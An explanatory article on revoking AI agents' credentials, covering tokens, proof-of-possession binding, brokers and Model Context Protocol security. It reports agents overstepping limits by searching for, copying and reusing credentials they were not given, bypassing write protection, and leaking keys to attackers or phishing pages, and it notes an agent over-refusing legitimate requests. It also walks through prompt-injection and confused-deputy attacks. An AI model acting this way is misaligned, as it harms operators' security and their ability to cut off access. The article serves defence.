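# Revoking an AI agent's credentials and its access to sensitive data or model weights

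## What a credential is and what revoking it ends

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task by acting on other computer systems, for example by querying a database, sending mail, running code or placing an order. Those systems accept requests only from parties they recognise, so the agent needs credentials. A credential is data, usually a token, key, password or certificate, that proves to a service who is making a request or what they are allowed to do. Revoking a credential means deliberately making it invalid before it would have expired.

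Operators revoke an agent's credentials for routine reasons, such as a finished or cancelled task, and for security reasons. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists among the triggers a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of calls, and signs of prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in text the agent reads. The mechanisms for revoking credentials are at least a decade older than today's AI agents. But a credential is only one of the things that let an agent keep acting, and revoking it leaves the others in place.

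### How a service grants a request

A person who wanted one program to fetch her data from another used to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a standard now in wide use, describes the problems with this. The program had to store the password and could reach far more of her data than it needed, and she couldn't limit how long it had access. She also couldn't shut out one program without shutting out all of them, because the only way to do it was to change the password they shared. OAuth gives each program its own credential, so she can revoke one program's access without affecting the others.

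The issuer is the system that creates credentials and can withdraw them, and the relying service is the one that accepts them and grants requests. In OAuth, the owner of the data first approves the access. The program requesting the data then sends this approval to the issuer and proves its own identity. The issuer checks both and creates an access token, a string that represents specific permissions for a limited time. The program presents the token with each request, and the relying service checks it before responding.

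Suppose a company uses an agent to read its customer database for six hours and write up what it finds. The agent sends ten requests a second, or 216,000 in total, and starts two sub-agents to do parts of the work. After a manager approves the job, the company's issuer creates a token that allows reading the customer tables. The agent's software attaches the token to every request, and the database checks it and returns rows. The manager plays no further part, and the database checks only the token, so a decision to withdraw access has no effect until it changes the outcome of that check. Each minute of delay lets through another 600 requests.

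Security specialists disagree a little about what counts as a credential. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) limits the word to things that a party presents to support a claim about who someone is (an identifier credential) or what they may do (an authorization credential). By this definition, a certificate is a credential but the matching private key is not, because its holder keeps it and only uses it to sign. This is too narrow for revoking access, because anyone who has the private key can keep producing signatures. It therefore makes sense to count the key as a credential too.

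### What an agent consists of, and where a credential can lie

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practice for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, describes how an agent turns that text into action. A surrounding program sends the model the instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. All the text the model receives at one step makes up its context window. The program uses the model's output to select a tool, such as a database query or a mail sender, then calls the tool and adds the result to the context. This loop repeats until the model's output or the program's own rules end the task. Many agents also store notes and files, called memory, that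 remain after a run ends. Each sub-agent has its own set of all these parts.

The program surrounding the model normally holds the agent's credentials in its settings, its working memory, or a file on the machine. A tool may have a separate credential for the service behind it, which the agent's program never handles. If a credential gets into the context window, for example because someone pasted it into a prompt or a tool returned a configuration file containing a key, the model can repeat it in anything it writes, including a note in stored memory or the instructions for a sub-agent.

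Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that it can't use or expose them and injected text can't manipulate it into disclosing them. In a well-built reporting agent, the model writes a query and the program adds the token, which never appears in the text. But this design rule doesn't guarantee that the model can't reach the token. If one of the tools runs commands on the same machine, the model may be able to open the file where the program keeps it.

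When the issuer revokes a token, every copy of it stops working once the database refuses that token, including copies in logs or notes. If the two sub-agents use copies of the reporting agent's token, revoking it stops them from reading the database too. But if the issuer gave each sub-agent its own token, they may keep reading until someone revokes those tokens as well.

### Authority, credential and copies

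If someone says an agent "has access" to a database, they may mean that it has permission to read the data, that it holds a working token, or that it already has a copy. Any of these can be true without the others. Authority is what a party has permission to do, whether or not it holds a credential that lets it do so. Access is what a party can in fact do by any route, including a live credential or a saved copy of the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the actions its authorization allows.

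Suppose the manager cancels the report after two hours and nobody tells the issuer. The agent no longer has authority to read the database, but its token still works for the remaining four hours. In that time the database returns rows for 144,000 unauthorized requests. The database is working correctly, because the token is still valid.

Now suppose the manager still wants the report, but a clean-up job at the issuer revokes the token by accident. The agent still has authority but can't use it, so the right response is to issue a new token. Either way, the rows from the first two hours remain in the agent's files, in its context window and perhaps with the sub-agents. Whether the agent may still use them depends on its authority, and no check at the database will test that. Deleting the rows while the token is live does little, since the agent can read them again.

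A credential can also exceed the agent's authority from the moment it is issued. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The system that issues the credential reduces this to a general permission to send mail, and the mail service, which checks only for that permission, correctly accepts a message to somebody else. Zhou and Zhang require that the approved policy permit every effect that the credentials and checks allow. When the manager cancels the report, the policy no longer permits any effects, so the requirement is not met until someone removes what the credentials and checks still allow, for example by revoking the credentials.

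### Revocation and the measures beside it

Several other measures also end something, and people often speak of them as if they were revocation. The table shows what each would do to the reporting agent.

| Measure | What ends | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token, at a time fixed when the issuer created it | The agent, its identity and its other credentials |
| Revocation | The token, by decision, before that time | The agent, its identity and its other credentials |
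| Rotation | The old token, after a new one has replaced it | The agent's reading, under the new token |
| Removal of identity | The agent's standing with the issuer, and so its means of getting new tokens | The running program, and any live token that the removal does not reach |
| Stopping the agent | The running program | Every credential it held |

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, after which the old one stops working. Kasselman and colleagues want each short-lived credential to be replaced automatically before it expires. Rotation works well against a thief who has copied the old token, because the copy becomes useless while the agent's work continues. It doesn't help if the agent itself is the problem, because the agent receives the new credential.

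Removing an agent's identity means deleting or disabling the record the issuer uses to recognise the agent. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that revoking an agent's current credentials is not enough when the operator suspects its identity has been compromised. In OAuth, for example, the issuer may give the program a refresh token along with the access token. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuer, to get more access tokens. If the operator revokes only the access token, the program may be able to use the refresh token to get another. South proposes that the removal spread to every connected system and purge the agent's permissions there.

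Surapani and colleagues give an agent's identity four possible states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion and auditors can still establish which agent did what. An issuer can refuse a retired agent all further credentials and still keep a record of what it did.

### A stopped agent and a revoked key

If the operator kills the reporting agent after two hours without revoking its token, the process stops sending requests, but the token still gives access to the database for another four hours. If it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, a copy in a log file works as well as the original. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed its plan, and a sub-agent on another machine can likewise keep running after the process that started it has ended. If someone restarts the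 reporting agent the same afternoon, it picks up where it stopped without anyone having decided again that it may.

In the opposite case, the issuer revokes the token after two hours and the database refuses it from then on, but the agent keeps running. The agent still has the answers to 72,000 requests, and it can summarise them, mail the summary or hand the rows to another agent without contacting the database. According to Zhou and Zhang, what revocation can still prevent depends on how far an operation has got. Revocation blocks future reads, but information that the agent has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release, and nothing can recall information that has reached a recipient.

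Revoking a credential does not cancel requests already in progress. If the agent ordered a bulk export one minute before the revocation, the export may well finish, because only the service doing the work can cancel it. Sometimes the operator cannot tell whether there is anything left to cancel. Zhou and Zhang describe a purchase request that times out. Revoking the permission prevents a second attempt, but somebody still has to find out from the seller's system whether the first one went through.

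The revocation still worked, because it ended the agent's reading of the database. The agent can't reach the rows it had not yet read or the records of customers who sign up in the third hour. An operator who also wants to end the agent's use of the data it has already read has to stop the program and deal with the copies.

### How an agent differs from a service account

Companies have long given credentials to programs. A nightly backup, for example, may run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as another workload of this kind, to which a suitable combination of existing standards applies. That seems right for the mechanics of revocation, since the issuer withdraws the token and the service refuses it, whatever kind of program uses it.

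An agent differs from a conventional service account in what it does with its credential before revocation and in how it responds when access is refused. Surapani and colleagues observe that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources defined in advance, so an engineer can read the code and list what the key is for. An agent chooses its tools as it runs, and the list can grow without any change to the code. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a tool for mail or payments, which Surapani and colleagues would require a new approval for. Their argument is based on how agents work, not on measurements of how often this goes wrong.

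An agent can also start other agents. South warns that the resulting chains of permission lack a clear mechanism for narrowing what each agent passes to the next, and every agent in the chain may hold something that needs revoking. Unlike the backup program, which only uses its key, an agent whose context contains a key may copy it into a report, a log or a message. An agent with tools for reading files may also find keys that nobody meant it to have by looking through its own environment.

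The reporting agent also responds differently from a backup program when its token is refused. The backup program typically records an error, perhaps tries again, and waits for someone to fix the problem. The agent receives the refusal as more text in its context, and the model produces a next step. Zhou and Zhang note that even after a timeout, an agent may change the details of its request, split it into several or switch to another tool. A refused token can lead the agent to look for alternatives in the same way, and it may have access to a second credential that still works.

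## What an agent can do with a credential it holds

To end an agent's access, the operator needs to know every credential the agent could present. The issuer's records show the credentials the issuer created for the agent, but not the copies the agent has made since or the keys it came across in other people's files.

### Holding, copying, reusing and finding

An agent holds a credential when any of its parts (the model, the surrounding program, a tool or the stored memory) can read or present it. If someone pastes the database key into the reporting agent's prompt, the agent holds it in the context window. The agent also holds a token that only the program can read, but the model can't repeat that token, so the operator can more easily work out where it may have gone.

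The reporting agent can copy a key without anyone intending it, for example when it saves the key in a note for its next run or when one of its tools prints the key to a log. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists places where anything in the model's context can end up, including the stored conversation, the record of the agent's steps, messages to other agents and the output that users see. These copies still work after someone deletes the key from the prompt.

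Reusing a credential means presenting it for a task it was not meant for. Suppose a salesperson asks the reporting agent, in its third hour, for one customer's phone number. The token allows reading the customer tables, so the database returns the row, although the manager approved only a report. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, which Surapani and colleagues describe as an intermediary acting with authority that the person making the request may not have. The token is not copied, and in the database's log the lookup resembles the agent's other 216,000 requests.

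A found credential is one that nobody gave the agent, such as an administrator's password in a configuration file it opened for another reason. Given and found credentials are harder to tell apart on a programmer's own computer. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, describes how coding agents inherit whatever is in the developer's environment, such as a key for logging in to remote machines, a token for the code-hosting service GitHub and a profile for a cloud provider. By starting the agent there, the developer puts all of these within its reach without deciding on any of them. When revoking access, it is safest to treat them as found, because no record connects them with the agent. If the operator revokes only what the issuer created for the reporting agent, any password that agent found will still work.

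### Credentials that agents give away

An agent can leak credentials without the model deciding to. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports 1,708 security issues in 520 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Programmers make the code print its settings to check that it works, and the software running the agent then feeds everything printed into the model's context window. An attacker could have used 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. Chen and Zhang's disclosures led to fixes for 91.6% of the cases where a key was written into the code, but people had already copied some of the skills, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. These figures count flaws in published software, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to leak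 a key in a day's work.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a set of fictional accounts and a simulated web, and recorded which data each model sent to which page. In one setting, the user asked the agent to sign in at a given address, and in half of the 512 scenarios the address led to a phishing page, which imitates a real service to collect passwords. The share of phishing cases in which a model leaked account data ranged from 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024).

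In a second setting, the agents sorted an inbox and nobody asked them to sign in anywhere. All seven leaked less, but they also failed to act on many more legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of the phishing cases, down from 31.2%, but failed to act in 88.3% of the legitimate ones, up from 6.6%.

The leak rates include sign-ins on pages that had the service's correct address but no encryption, which many people wouldn't call phishing. These pages made up one eighth of the phishing cases. Opus 4.8 signed in on 90.6% of them when the user asked it to, which accounts for about 29 of its 80 leaks in the first setting. An eavesdropper could have read the password, but the agent had not mistaken a stranger's site for the real one. Most models leaked passwords less often when Ahmed and colleagues gave them the official address and told them to compare it with the page's address. GPT-5-mini's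 leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%.

An agent can also hand over credentials when nobody has asked for them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on many models. In one test, the agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of a made-up pie shop. In the field for an email address, it entered its whole credential store, including passwords, a GitHub token and API keys, which are strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service. The agent was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about leading models.

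In another test, someone asked OpenClaw for the refresh token of a test Gmail account. The agent sent it in a Telegram chat, then immediately warned that this was a security risk and advised the user to revoke the token and generate a new one. Until someone revoked it, anyone who read the chat could have used the token to keep getting new access tokens.

Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells identity management. They don't report how many times they ran each test, so their results show that agents can fail in these ways, but not how often. Kirk says in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that an attacker has to work "long and slow" to trick an agent. That may be true of the more cautious models, but the pie shop's form involved no trick.

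METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a theft in March 2026 in which an attacker got a key from an AI agent. One of METR's researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine, with a dashboard that should have required a login. A flaw in the dashboard silently switched the login off, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach it. The attacker asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with a model provider, and the agent revealed it. Over about three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth roughly $600,000, which the provider had given METR for free.

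The exposure lasted three weeks, at nearly $29,000 a day. METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. It often runs evaluations that use models very heavily, so it was used to high usage and odd error messages. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so it had no bill that could have revealed the problem, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The attacker had also installed a login key on the machine to get back in later. Revoking only the stolen key would have stopped the spending, but the attacker could still have read any new key the researcher put on the machine. METR stopped the machine, revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced every credential that had been on the machine.

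### Credentials that agents use without permission

An agent can also misuse a credential itself, often to finish its task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the models' safety tests, describes a case from internal use. A job on a remote machine couldn't read its files in the cloud. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorized it to look for credentials or move them.

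In this one episode, the agent found credentials, copied them and reused them. The tokens were then on two machines, so deleting them from one would have left copies on the other. OpenAI also simulated internal coding work and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, though it describes the absolute rates as low. Those actions include deleting data and disabling monitoring, so the rates cover much more than the misuse of credentials.

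In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested a situation much like the one after a revocation. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue each one, playing both the user and the computer. The agent under test had to submit some code, its own credential failed, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Each of the three agents tested used the colleague's credential in one to six of its 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the code from the colleague's account. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, it used the colleague's account again to do so.

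In some of the other 94 to 99 runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential, so those runs were not refusals. The rate among agents that saw the credential is therefore higher than the reported rate, by an unknown amount.

Lim and Neo also gave agents a task that required editing a write-protected file, and the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. When a project rule forbade this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 runs. The test used a protected file rather than a credential, and an agent may mistake the protection for a fault it should fix. Still, the result suggests that an operator can't rely only on telling an agent that its access has ended.

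Evidence is mixed on whether newer models are more careful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the task was impossible but an obviously unwanted shortcut was available, such as taking credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 took such shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5. But it used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a real attack in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

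### Bearer tokens and bound tokens

METR's attacker could spend the credits because the stolen key, like a bearer token, worked for anyone who had it. Passwords and most other API keys work the same way. The US standards agency NIST has warned that static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens don't prove the identity of whoever presents them, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

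A bound token works only together with proof that the sender has a particular private key. The method relies on a pair of keys. A program signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which doesn't reveal the private one. The standard RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), applies this to access tokens. For the reporting agent, it would work like this:

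1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key to itself.
2. The program asks the issuer for a token. With the request it sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key, called a proof.
3. The issuer checks the signature and creates a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key. The fingerprint is a short value computed from the key, and in practice no other key produces the same one.
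4. For each query, the program signs a new proof. The proof states the type of request, the address it is going to, the time and a number that the program never uses again. It also contains a fingerprint of the token.
5. The database checks that the signature is valid, that the proof is recent and matches both the request and the token, and that the public key has the fingerprint recorded in the token. If any check fails, the database refuses the request.

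An older standard, RFC 8705 by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), binds the token to a certificate instead. When the program opens an encrypted connection, it presents its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The issuer records the certificate's fingerprint in the token, and the database checks that fingerprint against the certificate used on the connection. The program proves possession of the key once per connection, whereas under RFC 9449 the reporting agent would sign ten proofs a second.

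If the reporting agent's bound token ends up in a log, a chat or a web form, a person who finds it there can't use it on its own, because they can't sign the proofs that the database requires. The reporting agent can pass a bearer token to the two sub-agents without the issuer knowing, but they can use a bound token only if they also get the private key or can have the reporting agent sign for them. It is cleaner for each sub-agent to have its own key and get its own token, because the issuer then has a record of all three agents.

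But binding doesn't prevent misuse by the agent itself. The agent has the token and can use the private key, so it can sign a valid proof for the salesperson's lookup as easily as for the report. A proof under RFC 9449 identifies the request only by its type and address, not its content, so the database can't use the proof to check whether a query belongs to the approved job.

Binding also fails if someone copies the private key along with the token, which is easy when both are files in the same folder. An agent that copies a whole credential store to another machine, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its three files, might take the key too. Hardware can prevent this by keeping the key in a chip that signs on request but never releases it. *Agent Authenticator* proposes this for agents. Passkeys, which people use to log in without a password, already offer similar protection, but they require a human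 gesture each time, so they don't suit an agent that works alone.

A key that can't leave the chip can still be misused on the machine it belongs to. Someone who takes over the agent's program can have the chip sign requests for as long as they stay in control. They can also have it sign proofs dated in the future and take those away with the token. As a defence against future-dated proofs, RFC 9449 lets the database require every proof to include an unpredictable value that the database has just issued.

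In METR's case, binding would have stopped the attacker from using the key by itself on another computer. But the attacker could also log in to the researcher's machine and might have been able to sign requests from there. The attacker would have lost that ability when METR stopped the machine, whereas the unbound key they stole would have worked from anywhere until someone revoked it.

Binding also depends on the relying service to enforce it. RFC 9449 notes that a service built only for bearer tokens will probably accept a bound token without requiring any proof. If the company's database is such a service, the reporting agent's token is a bearer token in practice, even if the issuer bound it.

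### Treating every readable credential as copied

An operator cutting off an agent has to decide which credentials to replace. One cautious rule is to treat every credential the agent has been able to read as copied, because nobody can check every place a copy may have gone. The operator can search its own logs and notes, but not a stranger's chat history or a web form that someone else runs. If the credential is a bearer token or key, a single copy is enough to use it, and a copy can do great harm before anyone notices, as METR's three weeks show.

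There is also a market for copied credentials. Biometric Update reports that Google's security researchers found a system holding more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services. The researchers also say criminals now search the configuration files of AI development tools.

Models often decline to misuse secrets. Kirk and Daly found that agents built on Anthropic's Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. In most of Lim and Neo's runs, the agent didn't touch the colleague's credential. These results are a reason to expect fewer deliberate misuses, but the operator can't use them to find copies of a credential. When a skill prints a key to a log, the model has no chance to decline. Caution also varies within one family of models. In another of Kirk and Daly's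 tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an image of a token to someone who had taken over its owner's Telegram account.

The stronger objection is the cost of replacing everything. Suppose that replacing a key takes $300 of an engineer's time and that a thief with a copy would do as much damage as METR's did, about $600,000. Replacing the key is then worthwhile if the chance that someone has a usable copy is above 1 in 2,000. If the key also runs a payment service and replacing it causes a $60,000 outage, the chance would have to be above 1 in 10, which seems unlikely for most well-behaved agents. The operator has to estimate this chance itself, because none of the measurements above gives it directly. Ahmed and colleagues measured responses to phishing, and Lim and Neo measured the use of a credential.

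METR replaced every credential on the machine, and its investigation found no compromise beyond the one stolen key. In hindsight the other replacements were unnecessary, but waiting for the investigation before making them would have been risky.

The rule seems right as a default for bearer tokens, passwords and API keys, with exceptions where replacement is very expensive and the operator has good evidence about what the agent read. Nobody can have copied a key that can't leave its chip, so for such a key the operator should worry about who can still use the machine. If the agent can still read the file where a new key will go, the operator has to stop the agent or cut off its access to that file before rotating the key.

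The rule is easy to follow for the reporting agent, because the operator has one token to revoke and no other system depends on it. An agent on a developer's computer may have been able to read dozens of credentials that the developer also uses every day, and replacing them could take days. The best way to reduce that work is to limit what the agent can read before anything goes wrong. A broker does this by keeping the credential where the agent can't read it.

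## Brokers that use the credential on the agent's behalf

A broker is a component outside the agent's reach that holds the credential for a service and makes approved requests for the agent. The agent sends a request and receives the result, but never the credential. Zhou and Zhang call this credential separation. In MiniScope, one research system they survey, a proxy handles the agent's requests throughout a session. In SUDP, another system they survey, the user approves an exact description of one operation, and a custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation.

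### One request, step by step

Suppose the reporting agent works through a broker and needs the number of new customers in each region.

1. The model writes the query. The agent's program sends it to the broker with a credential of its own, which identifies the reporting agent and works only at the broker.
2. The broker checks that credential and looks up the agent's entry in its policy. The entry allows the agent to read the customer tables for six hours, at up to ten requests a second, but not the columns with payment details.
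3. If the policy allows the query, the broker adds the database token and forwards it. Otherwise the broker returns a refusal, and the database never receives the query.
4. The database checks the token as usual and returns its answer to the broker.
5. The broker removes anything the agent shouldn't have, such as a credential that turns up in an error message, and passes on the rest.
6. The broker records the agent, the query, the decision and the size of the answer in a log that the agent can't change.

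Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding authorization when the agent calls a tool, rather than giving the agent a broad credential at the start.

When the manager cancels the report after two hours, an administrator changes the agent's entry so that the broker refuses all its requests. The agent's next request, a tenth of a second later, fails. The database token is still valid, so other agents can keep using it through the broker. Nobody has to search logs and chat histories for copies of the token, because the agent never had it. If the two sub-agents have their own entries, the administrator has to change those too.

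The change works this quickly only if the broker reads the current policy at every request. If it refreshes the policy only once a minute, up to 600 more requests can get through.

A broker would have limited the theft from METR. The agent wouldn't have had the key, so it couldn't have revealed it. The attacker might still have sent requests through the broker from the researcher's machine, but the broker could have capped daily spending. With a cap of $2,000 a day, three weeks of theft would have cost at most $42,000 instead of roughly $600,000.

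### Redell's revocable intermediary

The idea of a broker that can cut off access goes back to operating systems research in the 1970s. In that research, a capability is a reference that identifies an object, such as a file, and lets the holder use that object. Programs can't forge capabilities, but they can pass them on. Once a program holds one, nobody else can take it away, not even the object's creator. Some researchers concluded that systems built on capabilities can't revoke access.

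Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this conclusion the Irrevocability Myth. Their answer is a method that Redell described in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974). Applied to a database and an agent, it works like this:

1. The owner of the database creates two small linked programs, a forwarder and a switch. The switch holds a capability for the database.
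2. The owner gives the agent a capability for the forwarder and keeps the one for the switch.
3. The agent sends its requests to the forwarder, which passes them through the switch to the database.
4. To revoke access, the owner tells the switch to stop. The switch discards its capability for the database.

The agent still holds its capability for the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes on requests. If the agent gave a copy to a sub-agent, that copy is useless too. Nobody can revoke the capability itself, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, but the owner can end the access it gave. Miller and Shapiro write in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs that capability systems can't revoke access came from analyses that considered only the arrangement of access rights. Such analyses leave out what a program like the forwarder does with the requests it receives.

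Miller and colleagues accept that the claim is true of capabilities that work like door keys, which people can copy and use directly at the lock. A shared database password works this way. With a broker, the agent doesn't have the database password, and the owner can cut off one agent without disturbing the others.

### How a broker becomes a confused deputy

A broker has permissions that the agents using it lack, and an agent may be able to misuse those permissions through the broker. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there,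 so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and couldn't indicate which one applied to a given file. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy proposes that the user give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who can't write to the billing file then has no such capability to give.

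Suppose the company's broker has one token that can read the whole database, and a payroll agent uses the broker too. If the broker checks only that each request comes from a known agent, the reporting agent can ask for the salary table and get it. It is safer for the broker to hold a separate, narrower token for each agent. The database then refuses the reporting agent's salary query even if the broker's check misses it. But the broker has to choose the token based on which agent sent the request. Miller and colleagues warn against trying every available key until one works, and a broker that retried the refused query with the payroll token would give the reporting agent the salary table.

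Separate tokens don't help if the same agent makes both the legitimate requests and the harmful ones. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. For example, a customer could use a comment field to tell the agent to look up somebody else's address. If the agent follows the instruction, the broker receives a query that the agent is permitted to make.

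### Brokers in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's program contains a client, and the tools are on servers. A server that calls another service, such as a database, can act as a broker. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in the protocol's public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

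The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) include two rules that support this design. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and it must not pass a client's token to another service. To call a service behind it, the server uses a separate token from that service's issuer. The reporting agent's token would therefore work only at the server in front of the database, and a copy in a log could not be used at the database itself.

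The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban on forwarding tokens. If a client's token also works directly at the service, the client can bypass the MCP server's limits and checks. The service's logs may also show requests as coming from the wrong party, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

The same document describes how a server can become a confused deputy. The attack is possible when the server uses one fixed identity at an outside service for all its clients, and lets new clients register themselves. For a server that connects agents to an online calendar, it works like this:

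1. A user approves the server's access to her calendar. The calendar's issuer stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in her browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the server, giving the attacker's own web address for replies. The attacker then sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The issuer finds the cookie, recognises the server's identity and skips the approval page.
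4. The server sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token that works at the server and can then use the calendar as if they were the user.

The attacker never receives the calendar's own token, so keeping that token secret doesn't prevent the attack. The protocol requires such a server to record which clients each user has approved and to ask the user before it forwards a new client's request.

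An agent can use the Model Context Protocol without having its credentials behind a broker. The rules in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are optional. Under these rules, servers that communicate with the agent's program through standard input and output, usually on the same machine, should take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings available to a running program. An agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to read those credentials.

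As Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out, the specification doesn't cover how a server proves its identity to the services behind it. Some servers use an API key from an environment variable. An operator therefore has to find out where each server runs and where it keeps its keys.

### The argument from never holding the secret

The argument that a broker makes revocation reliable has three premises:

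1. An agent can't leak a credential it never held.
2. The broker is the agent's only route to the service.
3. The broker checks every request against the current policy.

If all three premises are true, disabling the agent at the broker ends its access to the service. The second and third together would be enough. The first supports the second, because a leaked credential could give the agent, or somebody else, another route to the service.

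This approach depends on the agent never holding the credential. As SC Media puts it in a report on Okta's tests of agents, "An agent cannot reveal a secret it never received". The operator therefore has to make sure that the agent never receives the secret. A customer record may contain a password, or a service may repeat a key in an error message, and the broker's filter may miss either one.

The agent may also reach the broker's stored keys. Many agents run in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the machine. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in a common program for running containers. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host machine's files. The paper also cites a test in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness. Running the broker on a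 separate machine is therefore safer.

The premise that **the broker is the only route** is probably the hardest to guarantee. The reporting agent might find an administrator's password, a backup of the database or another agent that can still read it. On a cloud machine, programs can often get credentials from a special internal address. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that a malicious server can trick a client into fetching that address and may then receive the credentials returned. One recommended defence is to send the client's outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

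The operator can also set the database to accept connections only from the broker. To test this, the operator can try to connect from the agent's machine with a valid password. If the connection succeeds, the database can be reached without the broker. This test doesn't find backups or other copies of the data, so the operator has to look for those separately.

**The broker checks every request.** Rashidi cites the Open Agent Passport, a system outside the model that applies a fixed policy before each tool call. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming nobody had compromised the system itself.

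Policies often have gaps, though. Another project in Rashidi's review tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A broker's policy can instead list what it allows, which should be harder to get around, but the list may still be too broad. If it allows any query on the customer tables, the broker can't distinguish the salesperson's lookup from the report. Rashidi also cites a study in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addressed this.

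An agent can also collect too much data through requests that are each reasonable to allow. If the broker allows all 216,000 queries, the agent may end up with a copy of every customer record. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in controlling agents.

These weaknesses allow harm before the operator acts, but they don't prevent revocation, because the broker can refuse everything from one agent without having to tell good requests from bad ones. Revocation fails if the broker has a flaw that lets requests past the check, or if an intruder takes the credentials the broker holds. Other shared components can have such flaws too. The 2026 OpenAI incident, described later, involved the compromise of a shared package service.

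Revocation also fails if the agent can edit the policy. Suppose a coding agent maintains the company's configuration files, including the broker's policy. The agent could restore its own entry after an administrator disables it. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the review depended on the policy's author being honest. The operator should keep the policy where the agent can't edit it and require a person to approve changes.

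With those protections, disabling the agent ends its access to the service for new requests. It doesn't take back rows the agent has already read, or data that a broker has already decrypted for it.

But the broker can reduce what the agent keeps. If the report needs only the number of new customers in each region, the broker can return those totals and withhold the individual records. When the manager cancels the report, the agent has regional totals but no customer names or addresses.

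### What a broker costs

If the broker fails, every agent that depends on it stops working. A broker that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The company can run a second copy, but then a revocation has to reach both copies.

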